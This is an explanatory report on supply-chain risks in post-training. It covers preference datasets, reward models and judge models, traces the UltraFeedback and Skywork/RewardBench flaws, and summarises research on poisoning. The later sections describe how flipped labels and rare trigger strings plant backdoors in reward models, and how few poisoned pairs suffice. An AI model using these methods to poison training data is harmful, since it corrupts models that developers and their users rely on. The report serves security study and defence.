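# Supply Chain Risks From Third-Party Reward Models and Preference Datasets

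## Preference data, reward models and the ways to tamper with them

Post-training is the series of shorter training stages that turn a raw language model, which can only continue a text, into an assistant that answers questions and declines some requests. One of those stages uses judgments about which of two responses to the same prompt is better. Developers collect thousands of these judgments in a preference dataset. They often use it to train a reward model, which predicts the judgments and so can grade new responses automatically. Few developers make all of this themselves. They buy labels from vendors, download datasets and reward models from public sites, or pay to have another company's model do the grading. The supply chain risk is that anyone who makes one of these components, or gains access to it before it reaches the developer, has some influence over every model trained with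 it.

Teams borrow preference data and reward models largely to save money. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook last revised in November 2026, puts the cost of a human preference label at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, and that of a label from a language model at under a cent. A small contract with a data vendor costs about half a million dollars. Many new teams therefore skip human collection and start from AI-generated labels or someone else's reward model.

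### One preference pair, from label to policy

Suppose a user writes, "I take warfarin. Can I have ibuprofen for my back?" Response A warns that the combination raises the risk of serious bleeding and suggests asking a pharmacist for an alternative. Response B tells the user to go ahead. An annotator marks A as chosen and B as rejected. The prompt, the two responses and the label make up one preference pair.

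The pair enters a pipeline called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) divides into four stages. First, the developer runs supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model imitates example conversations. Second, the SFT model writes pairs of responses and people label them. Third, the developer trains the reward model on the labels. Fourth, the developer uses the reward model to train the policy, the language model that will become the product.

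Labels in this scheme are relative. Lambert points out that the chosen response only has to be better than the rejected one, and sometimes both are wrong. Bad labels are therefore hard to spot by eye, because many honestly labeled pairs also look odd.

To build the reward model, the developer usually takes a copy of the SFT model and adds a small output layer that produces a single number, the score $r$. Training rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952, which turns the difference between two scores into a probability that one response beats the other:

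$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the recorded label:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

If a half-trained reward model scores the warning (A) at 2.0 and the go-ahead (B) at 0.5, the correct label gives a difference of 1.5, a probability $\sigma(1.5)$ of about 0.82 and a loss of 0.20. If the label is flipped, so that B counts as chosen, the difference becomes −1.5, the probability drops to 0.18 and the loss rises to 1.70. The size of the correction to the scores is proportional to $1-\sigma$, which is 0.18 for the correct pair and 0.82 for the flipped one. The flipped pair therefore produces a correction about four and a half times as large, and the better the reward model already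 is, the larger the correction from a wrong label.

That doesn't mean a few wrong labels ruin everything. If the same comparison came up many times and one label in ten were wrong, the loss would bottom out where $\sigma = 0.9$, a score difference of about 2.2 in favour of A. The ranking survives with less confidence behind it, and flips scattered at random would have to reach half of the labels to reverse it. An attacker gets round this by concentrating the flips on prompts that share some feature. Among those prompts the false labels can be the majority even if they make up one per cent of the dataset. (The arithmetic treats each kind of prompt separately. Real reward models generalise from one prompt to another, which is why the question needs experiments.)

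The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every score does not change the result. A raw score of 3.1 from a downloaded reward model is therefore uninformative on its own, and a buyer has to check how the model ranks responses.

In the last stage the policy writes fresh responses to a stock of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. The classic algorithm is proximal policy optimization (PPO). Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, write its objective as

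$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{SFT}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ a response and $\pi$ the policy. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) term measures how far the policy has drifted from the SFT model, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalises that drift. The optimal policy multiplies each response's probability under the SFT model by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescales the results to sum to 1. If the SFT model gave the warning and the go-ahead equally often, a score 1.5 higher for the warning would produce odds of 4.5 to 1 in its favour at $\beta = 1$, and 20 to 1 at $\beta = 0.5$. If the reward model had learned the flipped label, the same odds would favour the go-ahead.

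The objective includes no check on the quality of the reward. The KL penalty gives partial protection, since a response that the SFT model almost never generates stays rare unless its reward is high relative to $\beta$. But according to Lambert, many recipes for reasoning models have dropped the penalty, partly because their reward functions are harder to exploit.

During PPO, the reward model scores the policy's responses by generalizing from the old labels, and no annotator sees those responses. A false preference planted by an attacker can therefore spread to prompts that nobody labelled, but it has to survive both reward model training and PPO. Rando and Tramèr expected RLHF to be harder to poison than SFT because the attacker can neither choose nor label what the policy writes in the final stage.

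### The shorter route: DPO

Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the reward model and trains the policy on the pairs themselves. Its loss has the same shape as the Bradley–Terry loss, with a log-ratio of probabilities in place of each score:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_{\text{chosen}}\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{chosen}}\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_{\text{rejected}}\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{rejected}}\mid x)}\right)$$

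The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage. Training raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the reference and lowers that of the rejected one. At the first step the policy and the reference are identical, so both ratios equal one and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69, whichever response is labeled as chosen. A correct pair and its flipped version therefore initially produce gradients of equal size in opposite directions.

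DPO takes little compute and is easy to run, which made shared preference datasets more useful to small teams. But it trains the policy directly on the preference labels, so developers have no separate reward model to test before training the policy, as they would with PPO.

### Judge models and verifiable rewards

A judge model is a language model that grades responses in words or ratings. The developer gives it written instructions, the user's prompt and one or more responses, and reads the verdict from its output. An ordinary chat model can do this without extra training. An attacker can tamper with a judge model's weights or its instructions, whereas a plain reward model has only weights to tamper with. If the judge runs on another company's servers, the developer may not control the weights or when they are updated.

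Judges can label preference pairs in bulk, which puts their mistakes into a dataset that others may download, or they can score the policy's responses during training. Developers also train judges specifically for this scoring and call them generative reward models. The one in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), from the chipmaker NVIDIA, reasons through the strengths and weaknesses of two responses, then gives each a helpfulness score and ranks them. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) cites evidence that generative reward models generalise better than Bradley–Terry models and are harder for a policy to fool, but Lambert finds that they tend to trail on benchmarks built for reward models.

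Verifiable rewards replace the learned scorer with a test. For a maths problem, a program extracts the final answer and compares it with the known one. For code, it runs unit tests. The reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Sanderson and colleagues argue that training on rule-based rewards is essentially immune to poisoned preferences because it uses no preference labels. That argument applies only to labels, but training prompts can also be poisoned. In *Backdoors in RLVR*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) planted a hidden behaviour through the prompts alone, without changing the verifier.

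Technical reports from the past year show that the shift to verifiable rewards has not made preference data obsolete. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) describes reinforcement learning with "verifiable or rubric-graded rewards" as a standard stage of post-training. A rubric is a list of written criteria for one prompt, which a judge model typically applies. The tasks in that work came from an outside vendor, Surge AI. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) starts with verifiable rewards as the primary stage and finishes with a separate round of RLHF for instruction following and general quality of interaction. In the newer *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA trained an "alignment teacher" mainly by RLHF, with freshly collected preference data.

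*Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) uses separate systems for verifiable rewards and for tasks that have no checkable answer, which it scores with a generative reward model. The verifiable system is not wholly rule-based. The developers use a model to check science and maths answers because it beat a rule-based maths checker by 2.0 per cent on average.

These pipelines also show how many outside parties can shape a reward. NVIDIA built the generative reward model for *Nemotron 3 Nano* on Qwen3, a model from Alibaba, and trained it partly on comparisons by visitors to a public website. For Nemotron 3.5, the reward model compares each response with a fixed one from Google's Gemma 4. Nobody has reported tampering in any of these parts. NVIDIA appears so often here because it publishes its recipes. The developers of the leading closed models disclose much less, and Lambert describes their mix of human and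 AI preference data as unknown.

### Poisoning, backdoors and honest error

Poisoning means deliberately altering training data to change what a model learns. It can cause a general shift, such as longer answers or more favourable descriptions of a product. It can also plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular word, phrase or topic. Without the trigger the model behaves normally, so it passes ordinary tests.

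The poison rate is the share of a training set that the attacker controls or has altered. In the data that Rando and Tramèr poisoned, a rate of 0.5 per cent meant 212 preference pairs. A reported rate can also be a share of only part of the training set. Sanderson and colleagues calculate their SFT poison rate from the 4,500 refusal examples in a set of 24,500, so their 2 per cent is 90 examples, or less than 0.4 per cent of the full SFT set.

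The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted. It should be compared with a baseline, because in tests by Guo and colleagues, models that had never seen poisoned data already gave harmful answers to between 9 and 25 per cent of the triggered prompts. Researchers also score success differently, some by reading the responses and some by running them through a clean reward model, so a difference of a few percentage points between two papers may mean little.

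Many problems in preference data arise without an attacker. According to Lambert, human annotators tend to favour long answers, certain formatting, strong openings and responses that agree with them. AI-written labels have their own biases, including a judge's preference for its own style. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisier but less biased than AI labels, and reward models learn consistent biases well.

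A malicious label can look identical to a mistaken one. Apart from intent, the two differ in their pattern across the dataset. Honest errors are scattered or follow common human habits, and their effects tend to show up in everyday use. An attacker can instead tie the errors to a feature that no test set contains. A developer who audits for quality will therefore catch some attacks by accident, particularly crude ones, but can't conclude from a clean audit that there is no backdoor.

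### Who could tamper, and with what

The positions below differ in reach. The entries describe typical arrangements, and contracts or access controls can widen or narrow them.

| Position | What the attacker can change | What the attacker can see |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator | Their own labels, and their own prompts where the job includes writing them | The labelling instructions and the responses on screen; not other people's labels or the reward model |
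| Data vendor | Any prompt or label in a delivery, plus the choice and training of annotators | The customer's instructions, the full delivery and often samples from an unreleased model; not the training run |
| Dataset uploader | Every prompt, response and label, and later versions of the files | The whole dataset; usually not who trains on it or what they mix it with |
| Reward model publisher | The weights, the data behind them, the accompanying code and the documentation | Everything about the reward model; not the policy or the prompts of those who download it |
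| Judge provider | A hosted judge's weights and hidden instructions, at any time, even for one customer | Every prompt and response that the customer sends for grading |
| Hub intruder | Files in somebody else's account on a model hub, under a name that users already trust | Whatever that account can open, including private files; not the training runs of downloaders |

A good deal of the research is about the annotator, who has the least power. In Rando and Tramèr's set-up, the annotator writes a prompt and labels one of the model's two responses as preferred, but can't write the responses. Their attack also assumes that the developer reuses the annotators' prompts in the PPO stage, because otherwise the trigger might never appear in the policy's training. They mention the simple precaution of having one person write the prompt and another rank the responses.

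A dataset uploader writes both responses as well as the label, so the constraint on the annotator does not apply. However, the uploader does not know which model will train on the data or how much other data will dilute it. Of the attackers in the table, only the judge provider can normally see the training data during training and adapt to it. Testing the judge also does not guarantee that it will grade the same way a month later.

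One attacker may have access at more than one point, and separate attackers may target different stages. SFT data and preference data often come from different suppliers. Sanderson and colleagues found cases in which two attacks that failed alone succeeded together. A security review that checks each component separately can miss such combinations.

### What the finished product contains

After PPO, the developer ships the policy but normally not the reward model, the preference dataset, the judge's instructions or the frozen SFT copy. Someone who inspects the product's files will find the policy's weights and the software that runs them, but no reward model to check for corrupted scores. DPO doesn't train a separate reward model, so even the developer has none to check.

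Some recent recipes add a step between the reward model and the product. Lambert describes pipelines that train several specialist models, each with its own rewards, and then have one final model learn from all of them. A flawed reward model would then affect the product through a specialist, and neither the reward model nor the specialist would ship. The main exception is a product that generates several answers and uses a reward model to pick the best, because it has to run the reward model alongside the policy.

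A corrupted reward changes the policy's weights, and that change is mixed in with all the others made during training. To trace that change to its source, an investigator needs the developer's records of which datasets, reward models and judges were used in the run, and which versions. Without these records, the investigator can only test the policy itself, and a backdoor responds only to a trigger that the investigator doesn't know.

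## Which datasets and reward models are shared, and how a flaw spreads

For openly published models, an investigator can rebuild part of that history from model pages, dataset descriptions and version logs. Many of these models trace back to the same few preference datasets and reward models, some of which date from 2023 and are still in use.

### The main shared components

The oldest of them is HH-RLHF, a set of human comparisons that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published for training "helpful and harmless" assistants. In June 2026, Hugging Face listed it with 169,000 rows and 39,100 downloads, although Anthropic had last updated it in May 2023. Like Rando and Tramèr before them, Sanderson and colleagues ran their poisoning experiments on HH-RLHF, so those results come from data that people use to train models.

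OpenBMB (2023), an open-source AI group, released the UltraFeedback dataset on 26 September 2023. According to the project page, *UltraFeedback* (2024), it has about 64,000 prompts, each with four responses from a mix of open and commercial models. OpenAI's GPT-4 rated every response for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and added written feedback. Users can turn the ratings into roughly 340,000 preference pairs. UltraFeedback came out as small teams were taking up DPO, and it supplied the preferences for two of the best-known early DPO models, Zephyr-7B-β from Hugging Face's H4 team and Tülu 2 from the Allen Institute for AI.

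NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 consists of human ratings on five attributes, such as correctness and verbosity. NVIDIA trained a reward model, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward, on HelpSteer2 alone and released the model.

The developer Skywork took another approach in September 2024 and collected no new labels. In *Skywork-Reward*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) describe selecting 80,000 pairs from existing public datasets and training two reward models on them. One of these models reached the top of RewardBench, the main public leaderboard for reward models. They also credit their data with improving many of the other top-ranked entries. This is plausible, because three of the ten leading open reward models that Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) picked in January 2025 for *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* were Skywork's own, and a fourth, URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B, was another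 developer's extension of a Skywork model.

| Component | What went into it | Documented uses |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | Human comparisons of two responses | Research on poisoning attacks |
| UltraFeedback (OpenBMB) | Prompts from public collections, responses from many models, ratings by GPT-4 | Zephyr-7B-β, Tülu 2, Notus-7B and several re-made datasets |
| HelpSteer2 (NVIDIA) | Human ratings on five attributes | Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward, Skywork's data, URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B |
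| Magpie-Ultra (Argilla) | Text generated by Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | Skywork's data |
| Skywork-Reward-Preference-80K | Parts of HelpSteer2, OffsetBias, WildGuard and four Magpie datasets | Skywork's reward models, URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward (NVIDIA) | HelpSteer2 | Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct |

In July 2025 Skywork published a second generation of reward models, the biggest of them trained on 40 million preference pairs. In June 2026 NVIDIA released the generative reward model used in the RLHF stage of its flagship model, the 550-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Ultra. The reward model's card, as reposted by FriendliAI (2026), permits commercial use, so other companies can train their own products with the same reward model.

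Download counts give only a rough idea of reuse. A counter records requests for files, so one automated test system can add thousands, while a company that copied the files in 2024 and has used them weekly since adds nothing. Copies under other names have their own counters, so their downloads would not show up in the original makers' totals. One user's collection, which Hugging Face lists under *The Flip Side of RLHF*, includes two reformatted versions of UltraFeedback, with 38,900 and 41,000 rows, and a copy of Skywork's data. Each of the three had fewer than 70 downloads.

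### How a flaw travels

A bad label can reach a new dataset through simple merging. Skywork selected its 80,000 pairs from seven public datasets without otherwise changing them, so any wrong label among the selected pairs carried over.

Merging does dilute the errors. Suppose a source of 20,000 pairs has 400 bad ones, a rate of 2 per cent, and supplies a quarter of a merged set of 80,000. If the other sources are clean, the new rate is

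$$0.25 \times 2\% = 0.5\%$$

which is still 400 bad pairs. The lower rate helps against scattered mistakes, but much less against concentrated ones. If those 400 pairs concern a single topic and the rest of the merged set has only 100 pairs on it, four out of five labels on that topic are wrong, whatever the overall rate.

Later selection can also undo the dilution. If another team keeps only the quarter of the merged set with the highest quality scores, and the bad pairs happen to have inflated scores, all 400 remain and again make up 2 per cent of the set, which now has 20,000 pairs.

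That kind of selection is common, and it often depends on somebody else's reward model. Skywork chose among the Magpie pairs by ranking them on the scores that came with the data, which a reward model called ArmoRM had produced. It first lowered the scores of two of the Magpie sets by 0.1 and 0.05 so that more pairs from the sets it preferred would be selected. ArmoRM therefore strongly influenced which examples the Skywork models learned from, although it contributed none of their weights or text.

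Skywork filtered the safety data in WildGuard with a reward model it had trained on the other three sources. It scored both responses in every WildGuard pair and kept the pair only if the response labeled as preferred scored higher. This is a sensible way to remove flipped labels, and Skywork saw better safety scores with little loss elsewhere. But the filter also discards correctly labeled pairs whenever the reward model ranks them wrongly, so the model's blind spots can carry over to the new dataset even if every remaining pair is correct. Auditing the dataset pair by pair would not reveal this problem, because it lies in the missing pairs.

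A reward model can also label the data. For Skywork's second generation of reward models, people annotated only the most informative examples. Wang (2025) explains in *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead* that a "gold" reward model trained with those annotations then labelled preference data gathered from elsewhere. An error in the gold model would recur wherever similar prompts appear among the 40 million pairs, and merging the data could not dilute it because the same model labelled most of them.

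A flaw spreads most directly when a reward model is used to train a policy. NVIDIA used Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward with a reinforcement learning algorithm called REINFORCE to train Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct, a chat model that it also released. HelpSteer2's labels thus influenced the chat model's answers through two rounds of training, and anyone who trains another model on those answers adds a third. Software libraries make it easy to reuse reward models. CAMEL-AI's *SkyworkRewardModel*, a component of a toolkit for building AI agents, automatically downloads the reward model from Hugging Face, and its documented settings don't include a way to specify a particular revision of the files.

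Developers also build new reward models from existing ones. The developer of URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B started from Skywork's 8-billion-parameter model, added new output layers, and froze the base during the last stage of training, so the new model kept whatever the base had learned by then.

No attacker is known to have used any of these routes, but two accidental flaws have spread through them. The people who found the flaws published enough detail to trace what happened.

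### The scoring error in UltraFeedback

Argilla, a data annotation company, found the error in late 2023 while preparing its own chat model, Notus-7B. Its staff were browsing UltraFeedback with the highest-rated responses first. According to Argilla, some responses had the maximum overall score of 10 but a highly negative written critique. The score and the critique were supposed to express the same judgment, so the score was wrong. The staff quickly identified hundreds of such cases and later determined that the problem affected about 2,000 examples.

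Argilla reported a bug in the UltraFeedback dataset to OpenBMB and told the H4 team, which had already trained its Zephyr model on the faulty scores. Argilla published its account on 1 December 2023, 66 days after the dataset's release. The written feedback in UltraFeedback helped greatly in finding the bug. If the dataset had contained only chosen and rejected responses, a reader would have had to judge each answer to notice anything wrong.

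Two thousand responses out of 256,000 is about 0.8 per cent, but the share of training pairs affected could be several times larger. Zephyr's version of the data used the overall score to decide which response counted as chosen, and a false 10 puts a bad response at or near the top of its group of four. If each of the 2,000 belonged to a different prompt, up to 3 per cent of the 64,000 prompts could have had a bad response marked as chosen. A model trained on those pairs would be taught to imitate some of the poorest answers.

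Argilla did not wait for repaired scores. It built a new set of pairs from the average of the four separate ratings, and the chosen response changed in about half of all cases. The bug affected some 2,000 examples, which can explain only a few percentage points of that change. The rest comes from the two scoring methods disagreeing about which of several decent answers is best. The 2026 revision of a dataset may therefore differ from the 2023 one in thousands of labels without either containing an error in the usual sense. *Helpful or Safe?*, a study of the same data, argues that combining four ratings into one verdict forces a choice between values whenever a helpful answer is not a safe one. Everyone who downloads the pairs also gets the results of that choice.

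Notus makes a fairly good natural experiment. According to Argilla's *Model Card for Notus 7B v1*, the preference data was the only difference between Notus and Zephyr-7B-β. With half of the chosen responses replaced, the results were:

| Test | Zephyr-7B-β | Notus-7B |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval (win rate) | 90.60% | 91.42% |
| MT-Bench (score out of 10) | 7.34 | 7.30 |
| Average of seven academic tests | 52.15 | 52.89 |

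These changes are small, and in Interconnects' *RLHF progress*, Lambert noted that differences on MT-Bench between Zephyr's training runs were often thought to be noise. The comparison can't isolate the effect of the 2,000 errors, since so many other labels changed with them. But it shows that a team watching these benchmarks would have had little reason to suspect the bug, which was found by reading the data.

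Argilla's new dataset then passed on a different flaw. Some of UltraFeedback's prompts came from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. Researchers at the Allen Institute pointed out that TruthfulQA was therefore no longer a fair test of models trained on UltraFeedback. Argilla had not known this when it trained Notus, and warned that the TruthfulQA results of both Notus and Zephyr were probably inaccurate.

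Argilla released the correction as a separate dataset under a new name. Hugging Face's *preference datasets for dpo*, a collection of Argilla's releases, lists the version with averaged ratings, a second version without the TruthfulQA prompts, and a third that keeps every rejected response instead of one picked at random. The version with the TruthfulQA prompts was still available in March 2026, with 312 downloads. When Notus's page was saved in May 2026, it showed 9,312 monthly downloads and still carried the warning about the model's training data. Users who fetch the weights with an automated script won't see that warning unless they also read the page.

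### The overlap between Skywork's data and RewardBench

RewardBench measures how often a reward model scores the better of two responses to a prompt higher. If the model has trained on the same prompts, a high score may partly reflect memorization. Nathan Lambert, one of the benchmark's makers, found that several top entries had trained on Skywork's preference pairs, which overlapped with the test.

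Lambert published the details on GitHub as natolambert, in *MagPie RewardBench Contamination (found through SkyWorks Preferences)*. A script looked for runs of at least seven words that occurred in both sets of prompts. The counts for each part of the benchmark add up to 673 matches, including 297 programming tasks and 233 maths problems. Some of the matches were clearly the same prompt, but others may only share a stock phrase.

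The source was Magpie-Ultra, which Argilla had generated with Llama 3.1 405B. In the Magpie method, a developer gives a chat model an empty conversation, and the model generates both the user's questions and the answers. The method doesn't copy prompts from existing sources, and Lambert "would never expect a Magpie dataset to be contaminated". Lambert thinks the most likely explanation is that Meta had trained Llama on some of these prompts and the model reproduced them, though their exact origin remained uncertain. If so, the test questions entered the dataset through Llama's weights, which a list of source datasets would not show.

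Skywork corrected the problem quickly. It opened the page for its first 8-billion-parameter reward model on 5 September 2024 and was editing the page for a corrected version by 14 October (Skywork, 2024). It confirmed the overlap, removed 4,957 pairs, about 6 per cent of the total, and published them separately. This number is much larger than 673 because one test prompt can match several training pairs. Lambert also released a cleaned copy and added a flag to the leaderboard for models known to have trained on the original data.

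Removing the overlapping pairs did not lower Skywork's RewardBench scores. The 27-billion-parameter model went from 93.8 to 94.3 and the smaller one from 92.5 to 93.1. The larger model's reasoning score also rose, from 96.1 to 98.1, even though the maths and programming matches would be expected to inflate that category. So there is little sign that the overlap had raised Skywork's ranking. But these are single training runs, and a filter based on shared wording misses paraphrased prompts, so some of the advantage may remain.

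The derived models were slower to change. Of the ten reward models that Christian and colleagues studied in January 2025, three months after the correction, at least two derived from the uncorrected data: Skywork's original 27-billion-parameter model and URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B. In July 2026, the URM page on Hugging Face still listed the original Skywork model and the first version of the dataset. URM had 62,006 downloads in a month. The harm to most of those users is probably slight, since overlap with a test distorts comparisons between models more than it distorts the model's behaviour. A preference planted in the same 4,957 pairs would have persisted in the same way.

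### What public records leave out

Both accidents came to light because the data was public, but the data for the reward models that Skywork released in July 2025 is not. Wang was suspicious of how far the largest of these models had outscored its rivals on seven benchmarks at once, but without the training pairs could only test the model from outside.

Some multiple-choice questions in the JudgeBench benchmark end with an instruction to repeat the answer letter five times. Wang removed the instruction and the repeated letters in the responses, which should not change which answer is correct. The largest Skywork model's score fell from 80.5 to 66.9 per cent, a loss of 21 questions out of 154, and four other Skywork models lost between 4.6 and 5.9 percentage points. This suggests training on material in the benchmark's format, possibly the benchmark itself, though Wang does not call it proof.

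Wang also objects that Lambert's flag can only mark developers who reveal their training data, which gives the others a reason not to disclose theirs. Wang suggests labelling every entry by how much its maker discloses, and keeping some tests private. *RewardBench 2* collected new prompts from people instead of reusing old ones. Models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original, but it is also meant to be harder, so the gap does not measure contamination.

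Closed laboratories disclose far less about their training, so an outsider can't tell whether a company has used HH-RLHF or UltraFeedback in a commercial model, filtered its own data with a downloaded reward model, or stopped using any of these after hearing of a fault. Download counts don't show who downloaded the files. The absence of any known case of a flaw spreading to a leading commercial model is therefore weak evidence that none has occurred.

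The open datasets also depend on the same companies. GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback, so any consistent fault in GPT-4's judgments would have passed into UltraFeedback, then into Zephyr and Notus, and into whatever others built from them. Investigators could document each step back to GPT-4 but no further, because OpenAI has not published the preference data that shaped its judgments.

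## How poisoned preference labels corrupt a reward model

Preference data always contains some wrong labels, and reward models trained on it usually work anyway. Yet since 2023 researchers have changed what a reward model prefers by altering well under 1 per cent of its training pairs. The Bradley–Terry loss explains both facts.

### Scattered errors and concentrated ones

Suppose annotators compare the same two responses many times, and a share $q$ of the labels favours A. Let $m = r_A - r_B$ be the margin, the difference between the two scores. The average loss is then

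$$\mathcal{L}(m) = -q\log\sigma(m) - (1-q)\log\sigma(-m)$$

The slope of this curve is $\sigma(m) - q$, so the loss is lowest where $\sigma(m) = q$. Solving for $m$ gives

$$m^{*} = \ln\frac{q}{1-q}$$

If every label favours A, the margin between the two scores has no finite solution and grows until training stops. Flipping 5 per cent of those labels at random lowers $q$ to 0.95, and the margin settles at $\ln 19$, about 2.9. Annotators also disagree without any attacker. If 75 per cent of them favour A, the margin is 1.10, and flipping a random 5 per cent of their labels lowers it only to 0.97.

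A trigger changes the result because it separates the false labels from the honest ones. A toy reward model for safety data shows how. Let $h(y)$ be 1 for a harmless response and 0 for a harmful one, and let $t$ be 1 if the prompt contains the trigger and 0 otherwise:

$$r(x,y) = (w + v\,t)\,h(y)$$

The harmless response scores higher by $w$ on ordinary prompts and by $w+v$ on triggered ones. Ordinary pairs have $t=0$, so their loss doesn't depend on $v$. Only triggered pairs train $v$, and if the attacker supplied all of them, each one pushes $v$ further below zero. Training can therefore keep $w$ at 2.9 while making $w+v$ strongly negative, which reverses the ranking only on triggered prompts.

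If honest pairs also contain the trigger, the margin on triggered prompts becomes the logarithm of the ratio of honest to poisoned pairs. With 50 honest pairs and 212 poisoned ones, the margin is $\ln(50/212)$, or −1.4, which is still a reversal. With 500 honest pairs, it is +0.9 and the attack fails. This is why many attackers in the literature use a rare string that no honest annotator would type.

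The toy model leaves out how hard the rule is to learn, so its formula can't predict how many examples that takes. Both responses in a pair share the same prompt, so if the trigger lowered every score by a fixed amount, the change would cancel out. The reward model instead has to learn that the trigger reverses the value of harmlessness, and apply that to prompts that weren't in its training data.

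### The first measurements

Rando and Tramèr published the first detailed numbers in 2023. To imitate a malicious annotator, they took random pairs from the harmlessness half of HH-RLHF, added a trigger to the end of each prompt and swapped the labels. They built reward models on the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA-2, a family of open models from Meta. They then measured each reward model's accuracy on about 2,200 pairs, first unchanged and then with the trigger added to every prompt. Accuracy is the percentage of pairs in which the harmless response got the higher score.

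| Poison rate | 7B, ordinary prompts | 7B, triggered prompts | 13B, ordinary prompts | 13B, triggered prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1 | 73.3 | 76.6 | 76.3 |
| 0.5% (212 pairs) | 74.5 | 42.5 | 75.0 | 45.1 |
| 1% | 74.6 | 42.3 | 75.8 | 42.0 |
| 3% | 74.1 | 38.2 | 76.4 | 29.5 |
| 5% | 74.4 | 28.2 | 77.0 | 28.7 |
| 10% | 74.1 | 27.2 | 75.2 | 28.4 |

Poisoning 212 pairs cut accuracy on prompts containing the trigger from about 75 to 44 per cent, averaged over the two sizes. Accuracy on ordinary prompts held steady even at a 10 per cent poison rate, as the toy model would suggest.

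The clean 7B model is right on 73.3 per cent of triggered pairs, so a model that reversed every one of its rankings would be right on 26.7 per cent. With 10 per cent of the data poisoned, the 7B model comes within a point of that figure. With 0.5 per cent poisoned, its accuracy of 42.5 per cent is consistent with the trigger reversing about two thirds of the rankings, assuming that right and wrong rankings are equally likely to flip. A couple of hundred poisoned pairs are therefore enough to make the reward model unreliable when the trigger is present, but a near-complete reversal took around 5 per cent of the data.

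Choosing the pairs more carefully did not always strengthen the attack. Rando and Tramèr also tried poisoning only the pairs with the widest safety gap, and only those about murder. At a poisoning rate of 0.5 per cent, both attacks were weaker than poisoning random pairs, with triggered accuracies of 49.1 and 54.4 per cent. At 3 per cent, both were stronger. Six other triggers, one of them a single token long, gave similar results.

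These experiments are now three years old, and Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward, released since then, is more than five times the size of the larger model Rando and Tramèr tested. They saw no clear sign that size protects a reward model, but cautioned that two sizes could not settle the question. They also assumed that nobody checks for hostile labels. Later researchers have adopted the attack as a standard test case. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) uses it as the most severe of three ways to flip a reward model's ranking.

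### When the attacker can only flip labels

Annotators usually receive both the prompt and the responses ready-made, so they cannot insert a trigger into the text. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) raised this objection to trigger-based attacks in *RLHFPoison*, and added that an odd word in the training data is easy to find. The attacker in their own method only changes labels.

One attack aimed to make a reward model favour long answers, which cost more where customers pay by the token, without harming its judgment of safety. The experiment used LLaMA-7B and the harmlessness labels of PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset of 330,000 pairs. The attacker flipped 5 per cent of the labels, choosing pairs in which the rejected answer was much longer and both were about equally safe.

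After training on these labels, the reward model scored the longer answer higher in 50.2 per cent of test pairs, up from 41.5 per cent. When the attacker picked at random among pairs with a longer rejected answer, the figure was 46.1 per cent. Accuracy on safety fell from 69.9 to 69.0 per cent. The effect on the reward model was modest, but it grew during the policy's training.

In a second experiment, they flipped labels only on questions that opened with one common word, which served as the trigger. On those questions, the reward model preferred the longer answer in 64.8 per cent of pairs, up from 32.9 per cent, and its safety accuracy dropped from 71.0 to 60.2 per cent. Fewer than a quarter of the prompts contained the word, so flipping 5 per cent of all labels meant flipping more than a fifth of the labels on triggered prompts. Most labels on those prompts were still unflipped, which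 would explain why the model's safety judgments only became less accurate, whereas they reversed in Rando and Tramèr's experiment.

Wang and colleagues' attacker has less control over the text but needs to know far more. The attacker must see the whole dataset and have a clean reward model to choose which labels to flip, although a public moderation model worked as a substitute, with a loss of about four points of safety accuracy. Flipping five per cent of the 330,000 labels means changing around 16,000, too many for one annotator to flip unnoticed. A data vendor or dataset uploader could do it more easily.

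Far fewer poisoned labels can be enough if the target is narrow. In *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) tried to raise or lower the score of one particular response by flipping the labels on the pairs whose responses most resembled it. On a 30,000-pair version of PKU-SafeRLHF, again with LLaMA-7B, flipping 0.3 per cent of the labels (about 90) succeeded 100 per cent of the time in both directions. To make the test hard, they promoted the response that a clean reward model had scored lowest.

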